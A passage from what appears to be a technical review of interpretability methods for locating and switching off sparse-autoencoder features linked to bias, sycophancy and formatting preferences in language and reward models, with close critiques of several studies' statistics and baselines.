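Several groups have published SAEs for open models, so researchers don't have to train their own. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four public collections and adds a fifth, for the assistant versions of Qwen3. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Qwen models, with dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 features per layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of Gemma 3 models in five sizes.

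| Collection | Models | Activations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 assistants, 1.7B to 8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output |

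Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, but sycophancy is mainly a concern in assistants. Researchers can apply a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model to the assistant version of that model, though it may reconstruct the assistant's activations less accurately.

The choice of layer depends on what the researcher wants to find. Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, trained a probe at each layer to tell whether a text ended with the correct answer or a stereotyped one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did best at layer 15, about halfway through. They also estimated how strongly each layer's residual stream influenced the answer, which peaked at the last layer. In the three models they tested, the two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart. Some of this gap would probably appear in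 any task, because the last layer's stream determines the answer directly. Still, a researcher who picks the layer with the best probe may be far from the layer with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

### From activations to a ranking

The researcher then runs both sets of inputs through the model and records the features' activations. Each feature has one activation per token, so the researcher must either choose one token or combine the activations from several. Tumurchuluun and colleagues use the answer token. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a study of sycophancy, uses each feature's maximum and mean activation over the whole input.

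Taking the maximum preserves a brief, strong response that an average would dilute, but it favours longer texts. If a feature fires at random on 1% of tokens, it will fire at least once in 39% of 50-token texts and 87% of 200-token texts. If biased answers tend to be longer, this feature will seem to detect bias. Cutting all texts to the same length avoids the problem.

The researcher now has one number per feature and input, a_i, and a label for each input. The simplest ranking rule is the difference in mean activation:

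Δ_i = mean of a_i on biased inputs − mean of a_i on controls

This favours features with large activations, so many researchers divide it by the standard deviation within the groups, which gives Cohen's d. A second rule uses the correlation r_i between the activation and the label, coded as 1 for biased and 0 for control. With two groups of equal size,

r = d / √(d² + 4)

so the two rules give the same order.

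The third rule asks how well the feature classifies inputs by itself. One can set a threshold and count correct classifications, or avoid choosing a threshold by using the AUC:

AUC_i = P(a_i is higher on a biased input than on a control) + ½ P(the two are equal)

The second term matters because most features are exactly zero on most inputs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation. A feature that fires mainly on controls has an AUC below 0.5. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) ranks features by |AUC − 0.5| to include these in its search for features related to collapsed lungs.

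The last rule, attribution, brings in the model's output. With F again standing for a measure of the bias, such as a difference in logits,

attribution_i = (f_i on the biased input − f_i on the control) × ∂F/∂f_i

Increasing f_i moves the model's activation x along the feature's direction d_i, so the gradient of F with respect to f_i equals d_i · ∇ₓF. As with head masks, one backward pass gives this gradient for every feature.

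Attribution also allows a useful check. The SAE writes x as a sum of features plus a reconstruction error e, so at a single token position

F_biased − F_control ≈ Σ_i attribution_i + (e_biased − e_control) · ∇ₓF

If the last term is large, much of the bias passes through activity that the dictionary doesn't represent, so ranking the dictionary's features won't locate that part.

An invented example shows how the rules can disagree. The AUC column assumes normally distributed activations for simplicity.

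| Feature | Difference in means | Standard deviation | Correlation | AUC | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The raw difference ranks A first, correlation and AUC rank B first, and attribution ranks C first. B indicates the biased inputs very well, but the model's answer doesn't depend on it, at least for small changes in B. If the labels come from the inputs, deleting every later layer of the model wouldn't change the rankings from the first three rules. These rules can find features that indicate a bias, but they don't measure what those features do. Attribution estimates a feature's effect on the answer, although, like the head-mask gradient, it assumes that F changes at a constant rate.

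After ranking the features, researchers read the texts that activate the top features most strongly, and test those features on inputs that weren't used to select them. *The Culture Within* (2026) did this for features that predict whether a model will resist a cultural norm. In Qwen's later layers, the best single feature had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87 on held-out records, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for the full activation vector, and the same feature was selected in every split.

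By contrast, *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used the same 85 prompts to choose features from a dictionary of 16,384 and to display their activity. Its author warns that a few surface patterns could explain the features' apparent specificity, and calls them candidates based on correlation.

### Thousands of tests

Suppose that none of the 16,384 features in a dictionary has anything to do with a bias, and a researcher tests each for a difference at p < 0.05. About 819 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

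0.05 / 16,384 ≈ 0.000003

With a threshold of about 3 in a million, the chance of even one false positive is at most 5%. This strict threshold will miss features with a real but modest difference, especially in small datasets. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) instead aims to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected features that are false. It uses Model-X knockoffs, a method that creates an artificial copy of each feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but add no information about the label. The method keeps only features that clearly outscore their copies.

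Neither correction helps when the difference is real but has the wrong cause. Suppose a feature fires on 80 of 100 biased inputs and 20 of 100 controls. For two yes-or-no variables, the correlation is called phi:

phi = (80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 0.6

A difference this large would arise by chance about twice in 10¹⁷ trials, so the feature easily passes the Bonferroni correction. Suppose one word, say "honestly", occurs in exactly the inputs on which the feature fires.

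| | Biased inputs: feature fires | Controls: feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Word present | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 |
| Word absent | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |

Within each row, the feature fires equally often on biased inputs and controls, so the entire difference came from the word. Testing on held-out inputs wouldn't reveal this if the researcher built them the same way, because the word would again be more common in the biased inputs.

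Holding the word fixed shows that the feature carries no information about the bias beyond the word, but the word itself may still matter. "Honestly" is probably an accident of how someone wrote the prompts, whereas a stereotype about nurses may depend on the word "nurse", and a feature for that word could help produce the biased answer.

Careful pairing removes some of these confounds. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)", so a feature for the letter A can't separate them at the final tokens. In the sycophantic prompt, the user has suggested A, which is wrong. In the honest prompt, the user has suggested B, and A is right. However, only the sycophantic prompt repeats the user's letter in the answer, so a feature that detects repetition could separate the prompts perfectly. Adding pairs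 in which the user suggests the correct answer would help distinguish repetition from sycophancy.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues hold the context fixed but change the answer word. One item mentions a grandfather and a grandson trying to book a cab by phone, and asks who was uncomfortable with the phone. They compare feature activations on "grandfather", the stereotyped answer, with those on "grandson". For each layer and social category, they keep the three features that best separate such pairs. This design filters out features that respond equally to both people. But a feature for words about old age would also separate grandfathers from grandsons, even if the model didn't associate old age with discomfort with phones. Asking the same question about something stereotypically associated with young people, so that "grandson" becomes the stereotyped answer, would help to distinguish a feature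 for old age from one for the stereotype.

### How often do features follow words?

The word in the example above is invented, but Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found similar confounds in real features. They looked for "reasoning features" by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary web text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into web text without reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active.

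Those percentages include effects as small as d = 0.2 and use each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features still showed a large effect (d of at least 0.8) from a few inserted words.

Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, the model had up to ten rounds to write text that contained no reasoning but might activate the feature, and to paraphrase reasoning in ways that might not activate it. None of the 248 features passed. The test is demanding, and the result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many features for a simple concept, such as French text, pass it. The result also doesn't rule out that many features represent reasoning together.

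They propose a reason why SAEs favour such cues. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue with strength a, plus a varied part with average squared length b² spread over n directions. Even with a perfect dictionary, the sparsity penalty λ reduces each coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that. The cue loses little because all its strength lies in one direction. For the varied part, the share of the squared length that survives is at most

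√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

When λ/b = 0.2, this is 48% for 100 directions but 0.3% for 900. Trained SAEs are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues present the calculation only as motivation. But it could easily apply to bias, because "I think the answer is" can look much the same in every prompt, while the ways a model might defer to that suggestion vary with the question.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) gives another reason to expect word features. Single tokens activated 76% of the features it examined in GPT-2, and most of the features in layer 8 responded to at least one of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens. Some of these features may also respond to a word's context.

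### Measuring bias in a feature space

BiasLens, from Gao, Wan and colleagues' *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), uses SAEs to measure bias by comparing whole concepts, without selecting features. For the concept "doctor", for example, it uses 150 sentences about doctors written by GPT-4o and 150 sentences from random web text. At each layer, a classifier learns to separate the two sets, and its weights give a direction for the concept.

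BiasLens then runs a short prompt such as "Identified as" and pushes the activations along these directions until each classifier is 99.9% certain that the concept is present. An SAE with 16,384 or 32,768 features encodes the last layer's activation before and after the push, giving z_before and z_after. The concept's vector is

C = Norm(z_after) − Norm(z_before)

and the bias score is

S = | cos(C_doctor, C_male) − cos(C_doctor, C_female) |

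Gao and colleagues checked the score against four measures of the models' outputs, using restaurant and film reviews. The six target concepts included food, service and acting, and positive and negative sentiment replaced male and female. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the six concepts.

| Model | Accuracy gap (F1) | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
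|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

The abstract reports strong agreement, with correlations above 0.85, but only four of the twelve are that high. With six concepts, a correlation of 0.94 means the rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. A correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, would arise by chance once in 60 tries. The table contains more strong correlations than chance would explain, but one of them has the wrong sign. The paper's text also gives different equal-opportunity figures for the Gemma models, 0.43 and 0.60.

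For gender and occupations, BiasLens scores had correlations of 0.79, 0.73 and 0.42 in the three models with SEAT, the vector-based test described earlier. Their correlations with a test based on the models' word predictions were lower, at 0.49, 0.31 and 0.15. BiasLens therefore seems to capture associations in a model's vectors better than it captures what the model predicts.

The SAE's contribution is also uncertain. In one example, the push towards "food" raised the share of active features with food-related labels from 0% to only about 15%. Computing the same score from the raw activations would show whether the SAE improves it. Like the SEAT score, S is an absolute value, so it can't show which group the model favours. Gao and colleagues interpret a score of 0.11 for surgery as a closer link between surgery and insured patients, but the comparison was between public and private insurance,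 and the score doesn't indicate which was closer to surgery.

Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *GPT and Prejudice*, do match individual features to concepts. They trained a small eight-layer model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot, and an SAE on each layer. They then ran 665 short prompts labelled with 11 concepts, such as male, female, marriage and wealth. They kept features that fired on 5 to 150 prompts with an activation above 5.0, and calculated

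ΔP = P(feature fires | concept present) − P(feature fires | concept absent)

For concepts with a positive ΔP, matches were ranked by average precision, which is high when prompts with the concept activate the feature more strongly than other prompts do. The best feature, in layer 6, detected "male" with an average precision of 0.74. Gender features were the clearest overall, and the links between gender, family and marriage persisted through the layers.

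The best gender features are convincing detectors, but many of the other matches may not be. A feature that fires at random has a positive ΔP for about half of the 11 concepts, so almost all of the 523 features that passed the firing filter would match at least one concept by chance. A random ranking has an average precision close to the share of prompts that contain the concept, so common concepts get higher scores. The mean for "female" features was 0.304, which would be well above chance if 5% of the prompts contained the concept, but close to chance if 30% did.

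Some links between concepts may also come from the labels. "His wife" counts as male, female and marriage, so a feature for the word "wife" could connect all three. Mahran and Simbeck acknowledge that their choice of prompts shapes the results. They aimed to study the novels through the model and didn't change any features. Their results show that the model represents themes from its training text, but a link between women and marriage in its features needn't lead to a prejudiced answer.

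### Features for misleading cues

The closest SAE counterpart to Gupta and colleagues' head experiments would run each question with and without a misleading cue and rank features by how much they change. Existing SAE studies of related behaviour mostly use other comparisons. For example, *A Few Bad Neurons* compares sycophantic with non-sycophantic inputs. A classifier using SAE features was right 93% to 100% of the time on inputs like those in its training data, and one using the model's own activations was right 100% of the time. Perfect accuracy could mean that sycophancy is easy to detect or that the two sets of inputs differ in wording.

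*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) uses prompts with little user pressure to find features that distinguish true claims from false ones, reading them at the last token before the model answers "Yes" or "No". These features should relate to truth rather than to a user's opinion. However, the correct answer is always "Yes" for true claims and "No" for false ones, so the features may also reflect the answer the model is about to give. Asking in half of the prompts whether the claim is incorrect would separate truth from the answer.

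*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), a related study of answerable and unanswerable questions, found that single features could classify each of its datasets with over 80% accuracy. Combining up to five features generally added little to the best one. High accuracy on a feature's own dataset is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a confound throughout that dataset.

### What automatic labels can establish

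Large dictionaries have too many features for people to read examples of each one, so researchers often use labels written by language models. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, lists one in GPT-2 small that GPT-3.5 labelled "instances of the word 'bias' along with related terms and contexts". GPT-4o mini described it as "references to bias in various contexts". The feature is one of 24,576 in a dictionary for the residual stream entering layer 7. It is active on 0.029% of tokens, or about 900 of the 3.1 million sampled.

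The catalogue also lists the tokens that the feature's direction would raise most if it acted directly on the output. They include "toward", "favoring", "bias" and "biased", which fits the labels. The labels and tokens together are decent evidence that the feature responds to discussion of bias, but no evidence that it is active when GPT-2 gives a biased answer. The feature could activate strongly on an essay against prejudice and not at all when GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with a stereotyped pronoun.

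Features chosen by their labels may not be the ones that cause a bias. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) selects sycophancy features by their descriptions and follows them through a model's reasoning. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) has a language model judge whether a feature relates to sycophancy, based on its description and top tokens. Either method could select a feature that responds to text about flattery and miss one that makes the model agree with a user but has a label that seems unrelated.

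Labels are also incomplete. Tumurchuluun and colleagues kept 1,741 Llama Scope features, but only 139 had labels on Neuronpedia. Of these, 123 matched the social category they were selected for, with descriptions such as mental illness, body weight or family roles. These matches confirm that the selection finds features about the right subject, but a feature about mental illness needn't encode a stereotype about it. Removing single features raised the measured bias in some cases and lowered it in others.

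Another labelling method doesn't need a language model. It finds the output token whose direction is most similar to the feature's, and checks whether the similarity exceeds that of 99% of random directions. About 47% of the Llama Scope features passed, compared with 0.8% of those from a multilingual dictionary for Qwen3-8B, which is no better than chance. That dictionary has about 26,900 features active at once, compared with 50 in Llama Scope, so it is not very sparse. The dictionaries differ in other ways too, so sparsity may not be the only reason for the gap.

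A feature's label is more useful as a prediction to test. For the GPT-2 feature, a researcher could write new sentences about prejudice that avoid the word "bias", sentences about biased coins, and prompts that reliably produce stereotyped answers without mentioning prejudice or bias. If only the first two groups activate the feature, the label is roughly right, and the feature is a poor candidate for explaining those answers.

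## What happens when the matched features are switched off?

Switching off selected SAE features can remove a bias. The clearest successes so far involve biases that depend on particular words or symbols, such as "she" in a biography or asterisks in a formatted answer. Results for stereotypes about professions are less consistent, and for race they reverse when the prompt asks for the answers in a different order.

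### Removing a feature and keeping the error

To switch off a feature, a researcher pauses the model at the layer that the autoencoder covers, encodes the activation x as feature values, sets the chosen values to zero and decodes the result. The new vector then replaces x. But it lacks the autoencoder's reconstruction error, ε = x − x̂, which the researcher has to add back:

x′ = x̂_edited + ε = x − Σ f_i d_i

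The sum runs over the chosen features, where f_i is a feature's value and d_i its direction. Whatever the autoencoder didn't capture stays in place, and tokens on which the chosen features are inactive don't change. The researcher can instead hold a feature at a fixed value c_i, such as its average on control inputs, by subtracting (f_i − c_i)d_i.

Shan and Mueller (2025) argue in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* that setting a feature to zero is more principled than setting a raw activation to zero. Most features are zero on most tokens, so the model often runs without a given feature active, whereas a head's output is almost never zero. The argument is weaker for dictionaries that are not very sparse, like the multilingual one for Qwen3-8B.

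If the researcher forgets to add the error back, the new activation is x − ε − Σ f_i d_i. Suppose x has length 100 and the autoencoder accounts for 90% of its squared length. The error then has length √0.1 × 100, or about 32. Losing it changes x about six times as much as removing a feature with a value of 5, and the error is lost on every token.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested how much the errors matter for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Removing the errors from the residual stream severely disrupted both models, while removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. But if the error is kept, any part of the bias that lies in ε survives the ablation.

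Tumurchuluun and colleagues switched off about 500 to 740 features per dictionary, one at a time, and measured the change on SHADES, a multilingual stereotype benchmark. The formula they give for these ablations doesn't add the reconstruction error back.

| Dictionary | Mean change in bias score | Ablations that lowered the score | Nominally significant reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | −0.055 | 62.5% | 9.6% |
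| Gemma Scope | −0.016 | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Multilingual, Qwen3-8B | −0.0008 | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Multilingual, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.0002 | 43.4% | 1.8% |

With the usual two-sided 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant reductions in about 2.5% of tests, so only the Llama Scope figure is far above chance. Even that average is hard to interpret, because if the baseline was the untouched model, every ablation at a given layer includes the same shift from the lost reconstruction error, whichever feature was switched off. Running the model on the reconstruction with no features switched off would measure that shift.

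The direction of the effect also depended on the dictionary. For stereotypes about disability, ablation raised the average score by 0.280 with Llama Scope and lowered it by 0.090 with Gemma Scope. Tumurchuluun and colleagues did not expect every ablation to reduce bias, because a feature that separates stereotyped answers from others may support either kind of answer.

### SHIFT

In their SHIFT method, Marks and colleagues start with a biased classifier and have a person decide which features it shouldn't use. Their data come from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting profession, gender or both.

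They tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Profession and gender correspond to different labels in half of these biographies, so a perfect profession classifier would score 50% on gender. The Pythia-70M classifier scored 61.9% on profession and 87.4% on gender, so it was mostly detecting gender.

Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the classifier depended on each feature, which gave them 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma-2-2B. They read the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to profession. Many of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero and then, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier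 on the same biased biographies.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Worst group" is profession accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
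| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although its training data included no male nurses or female professors. Retraining on biased data didn't bring the bias back, because the features that carried gender were still off. Retraining mattered most for Gemma, where the ablation alone had damaged the classifier.

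The random baseline is easy to beat, since a random feature is usually inactive on a given text and switching it off does nothing. A harder test would use random features about as active on the biographies as the chosen ones. Marks and colleagues designed the experiment and judged the features themselves, so they knew the unwanted signal was gender, although they say SHIFT works without knowing the signal in advance.

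### Does SHIFT need more than word detection?

A later critique re-ran the Pythia experiment and found that ten of the 55 features came from the autoencoder directly after the embedding layer. At that point the model has looked up a vector for each token but hasn't yet combined any of them, so a feature there can respond to "she" or "his" but not to anything that depends on context.

| Features switched off in Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
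|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 after the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

The ten word-level features achieved almost the full effect and helped the worst group more than the other 45 combined. The critics then did without the autoencoder. They deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained a new classifier on layer 1 of the model. It scored 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, accuracy was 86.5%.

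Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, had found nearly the same thing. Their classifier's accuracy rose from 59% without ablation to 86% with ablation only after the embedding layer, 84% with ablation only in the later layers and 88% with both. It reached 90% with a single autoencoder at layer 4, of a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the largest features.

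The critics acknowledge that these results don't show that SHIFT fails, but that the task is too easy to reveal whether an autoencoder has found gender as a concept or only gendered words. The distinction matters for stereotypes. Removing the word "she" from a text fixes a classifier that relies on it to label someone a nurse, but it doesn't remove a model's association of nursing with women.

The bias in this experiment is also in the added classifier, not in the language model's own writing. Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma-2-2B to distinguish professors from nurses. The classifiers relied mostly on profession, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender, so the researchers switched off *profession* features to improve gender classification. Accuracy on gender rose to 83% at best. They report that the balance between profession and gender depended on training settings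 such as batch size.

They also turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, in which a language model judges the features instead of a person. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, includes a version of it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

S = (A_ablated − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

A is accuracy on the intended label, and A_balanced is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on that label without the confound. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scores 86% on Pythia and 30% on Gemma in the original experiment. The automatic test adds product reviews, in which product type is confounded with sentiment. Sentiment is harder to remove by deleting a short list of words, so this is a better test, although it is still very different from testing for a stereotype in a model's own answers.

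In a related test, Karvonen and colleagues switched off features chosen for one class and checked whether classifiers for other classes still worked. An autoencoder with random weights did relatively well when no judge screened its features. They attributed this to the roughly 9,000 features it had active at once, far more than the 2,304 entries in Gemma's residual stream. A good score therefore need not mean that training found meaningful features, which makes an untrained autoencoder a useful control.

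### Removing stereotypes while keeping recognition

Removing everything a model represents about gender would remove gender stereotypes, but it would also stop the model from recognising that Amparo is usually a woman's name. Shan and Mueller tested whether stereotypes can be separated from this kind of recognition in Gemma-2-9B. Each of their prompts lists eight names or professions for the model to label. In some tasks the labels are races or genders, which have a correct answer for names but reveal a stereotype for professions. In another task, the model labels each profession with the level of education it needs.

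The researchers used two of the ranking rules described earlier to select up to 100 features per layer. Attribution picks features with a large estimated effect on the next word, and correlation picks features whose activity tracks a demographic label. They then zeroed the selected features at the last token before the dash in lines such as "nurse - Female".

For gender and race, they measured bias as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's labels for a profession and an even split:

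KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

P(c) is the share of labels in category c, and R(c) is the reference share. The published values are consistent with base-2 logarithms, which give 0 for an even split. If every label is the same, they give 1 for two genders or 2 for four races. For education, the reference is the distribution in US labour statistics.

| Features selected on | Bias measured | None off | Attribution features off | Correlation features off |
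|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Race of professions | 0.910 | 0.599 | 1.125 |
| Race of professions | Race of professions | 0.910 | 0.700 | 1.011 |
| Gender of names | Gender of professions | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.656 |
| Gender of professions | Gender of professions | 0.686 | 0.662 | 0.690 |
| Education of professions | Education of professions | 1.692 | 2.969 | 1.172 |

The most impressive result was on race, where switching off attribution features selected on names reduced stereotyping by 34%, while accuracy in recognising the race of names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. Switching off correlation features selected on names left that accuracy intact, at 95.2%, but increased the bias by 24%. Switching off correlation features selected on professions lowered name accuracy to 81.1% and increased the bias by 11%. These results support choosing features by their effect on the answer, as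 does D'Souza's failure to change GPT-2's stereotypes using classifier-based units.

Even so, the improvement was uneven. Labels for sheriffs, engineers and developers moved much closer to an even split, but those for janitors and carpenters moved further from it. In the race–profession category, only 74% of labels were valid on average across the ablations.

The gender result is much weaker than the headline reduction of 6% makes it look, because the reduction probably comes from about three changed labels out of 328. Each of the 41 professions appears in only eight prompts. If the model gives a profession the same gender in all eight and then changes one label, the KL for that profession falls by 0.54, or by 0.59 if only seven labels are valid. Shan and Mueller name three professions that improved, the CEO (0.54), the supervisor (0.54) and the cook (0.59), and say that nearly all the others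 stayed the same. These three changes account for almost the entire drop in the average from 0.686 to 0.644.

For education, the pattern is reversed. Switching off attribution features increased the bias by 75%, because the model then almost always answered "Bachelor". Its answers for teachers went from 75% Bachelor and 25% Master to 100% Bachelor. Switching off correlation features cut the bias by 31%, but this isn't clearly an improvement for every profession. In the appendix, the answers for lawyers went from 100% Doctoral to 43%, with the rest split between Bachelor and Master, but according to the main text they moved towards the PhD.

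Shan and Mueller found that the attribution features that reduced race and gender bias respond to dates, numbers, technical terms and programming syntax. They suggest that the model uses formal language as a stand-in for competence, and competence as a stand-in for race or gender. A simpler explanation is that these features help the model write a rigidly formatted list. Across the tasks, switching off attribution features raised the perplexity of the output by 30% on average, compared with 4% for correlation features. Shan and Mueller treat perplexity mainly as a sign of messy formatting.

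The other prompt order puts the label first, as in "Female - nurse". Here every ablation aimed at race made the model worse at recognising names and *increased* racial bias. The gender ablations still reduced bias, but also lowered accuracy. The position of the ablation may be part of the reason. It happens at the last token before the dash, which in this order is the label itself, so the model has already produced the label and the ablation can affect only the rest of that line and the lines after it. The two orders are therefore not equivalent tests of the same mechanism, and the reversal for race shows that the successful result is narrow.

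Winogender, a more natural test, gives better support for the gender features. It has 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the stereotype for the occupation. Switching off attribution features raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%. Overall accuracy rose from 78.5% to 81.4%, which implies that the gain came entirely from these sentences and that accuracy on the other 480 fell slightly, from about 83.0% to 82.3%.

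However, the choice of features hardly mattered. Correlation features raised accuracy on the 240 sentences to 78.6%, and features that both methods selected raised it to 78.3%, although this last set had slightly increased gender bias in the lists. Shan and Mueller compare these sets with one another but not with random features, so it isn't clear how much of the gain depends on finding the right ones.

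### Formatting in reward models

The control problem is much easier when the bias concerns formatting. Reward models score answers, and developers use the scores to train assistants. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models' preference for answers with Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. Deleting the symbols from an answer leaves the same words in the same order, so any difference in score comes from formatting. No similar deletion makes a stereotyped answer neutral while leaving everything else the same.

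Sun and colleagues generated 500 of these pairs with GPT-4.1 mini. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of an answer and looked for features that were consistently much more active on the Markdown version. They then set the ten best features across the first ten layers to zero. Several of these features detect double asterisks, list markers or headings. This task needs features that detect symbols, whereas in SHIFT such features raised doubts about what the autoencoder had learned.

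RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. The correct answer has better formatting than the incorrect one on Easy items, the same formatting on Normal items, and worse formatting on Hard items. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the six Llama-based reward models.

| Reward model | Intervention | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 |
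| Skywork | Ten features off | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 |
| URM | None | 83.9 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| URM | Ten features off | 78.3 | 73.0 | 61.0 |
| Tulu | None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 |
| Tulu | Ten features off | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 |

Across all six, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard items and fell by 5.1 on Easy ones, where good formatting had been a helpful clue. It fell by only 1.0 on Normal items. This pattern is consistent with the ablation weakening the preference for formatting and leaving the rest of the model's judgement mostly intact. The average gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank by roughly 30%, from about 42 points to 29. The method also raised Hard accuracy in a Gemma-based reward model, from 39.1% to 44.8%.

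Sun and colleagues replaced the activation with its reconstruction and didn't add back the error. They used only layers 0 to 9 to limit this error, because autoencoders trained on the base model reconstruct the reward model's later layers poorly. Even there, the reconstruction changed the reward score by 0.65 to 1.14 on average. Their main results don't include a run with the reconstruction alone, so they don't separate the reconstruction's effect on accuracy from that of the ten features.

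Skywork's gain on Hard items was 1.4 points with features selected from 100 pairs and 9.2 with features selected from 500, although the paper describes the two as giving comparable performance. Using Skywork's features in the Tulu reward model overcorrected badly, raising Hard accuracy to 62.3% but lowering Easy accuracy to 54.2% and Normal accuracy to 63.4%.

In a smaller test of politeness bias, adding phrases such as "glad to help" to 200 incorrect answers lowered Skywork's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%. The change is only about ten items, but it suggests that the method isn't limited to punctuation.

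### Do features do better than simpler methods?

The most direct comparison comes from the same reward models. Instead of using an autoencoder, Sun and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for Markdown and plain answers at each layer and subtracted it:

h′ = h − d, where d = mean of (h_Markdown − h_plain)

Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. Sun and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. The comparison is too weak to support this, because the baseline subtracts the same vector from every answer, whether or not it contains Markdown. If the reward depended linearly on h, both answers in a pair would lose the same amount, and the preference between them wouldn't change. Any effect has to come from nonlinear steps later in the model.

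Subtracting at several layers makes the problem worse. The residual stream carries earlier differences forward, so the method can remove the same difference repeatedly. Skywork appears to have been overcorrected in this way. Its accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy items and rose to 81.5% on Hard ones, which means it had come to strongly prefer plain text.

A fairer baseline would remove only what each answer has along the difference direction. With u as that direction at length one,

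h′ = h − (h · u)u

Markdown and plain answers then both have a value of zero along u. Jahan applied the same operation to the outputs of attention heads, using four directions instead of one. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that both masking features and projecting out their directions also affected performance on other tasks, until the encoder weights were blended before projecting.

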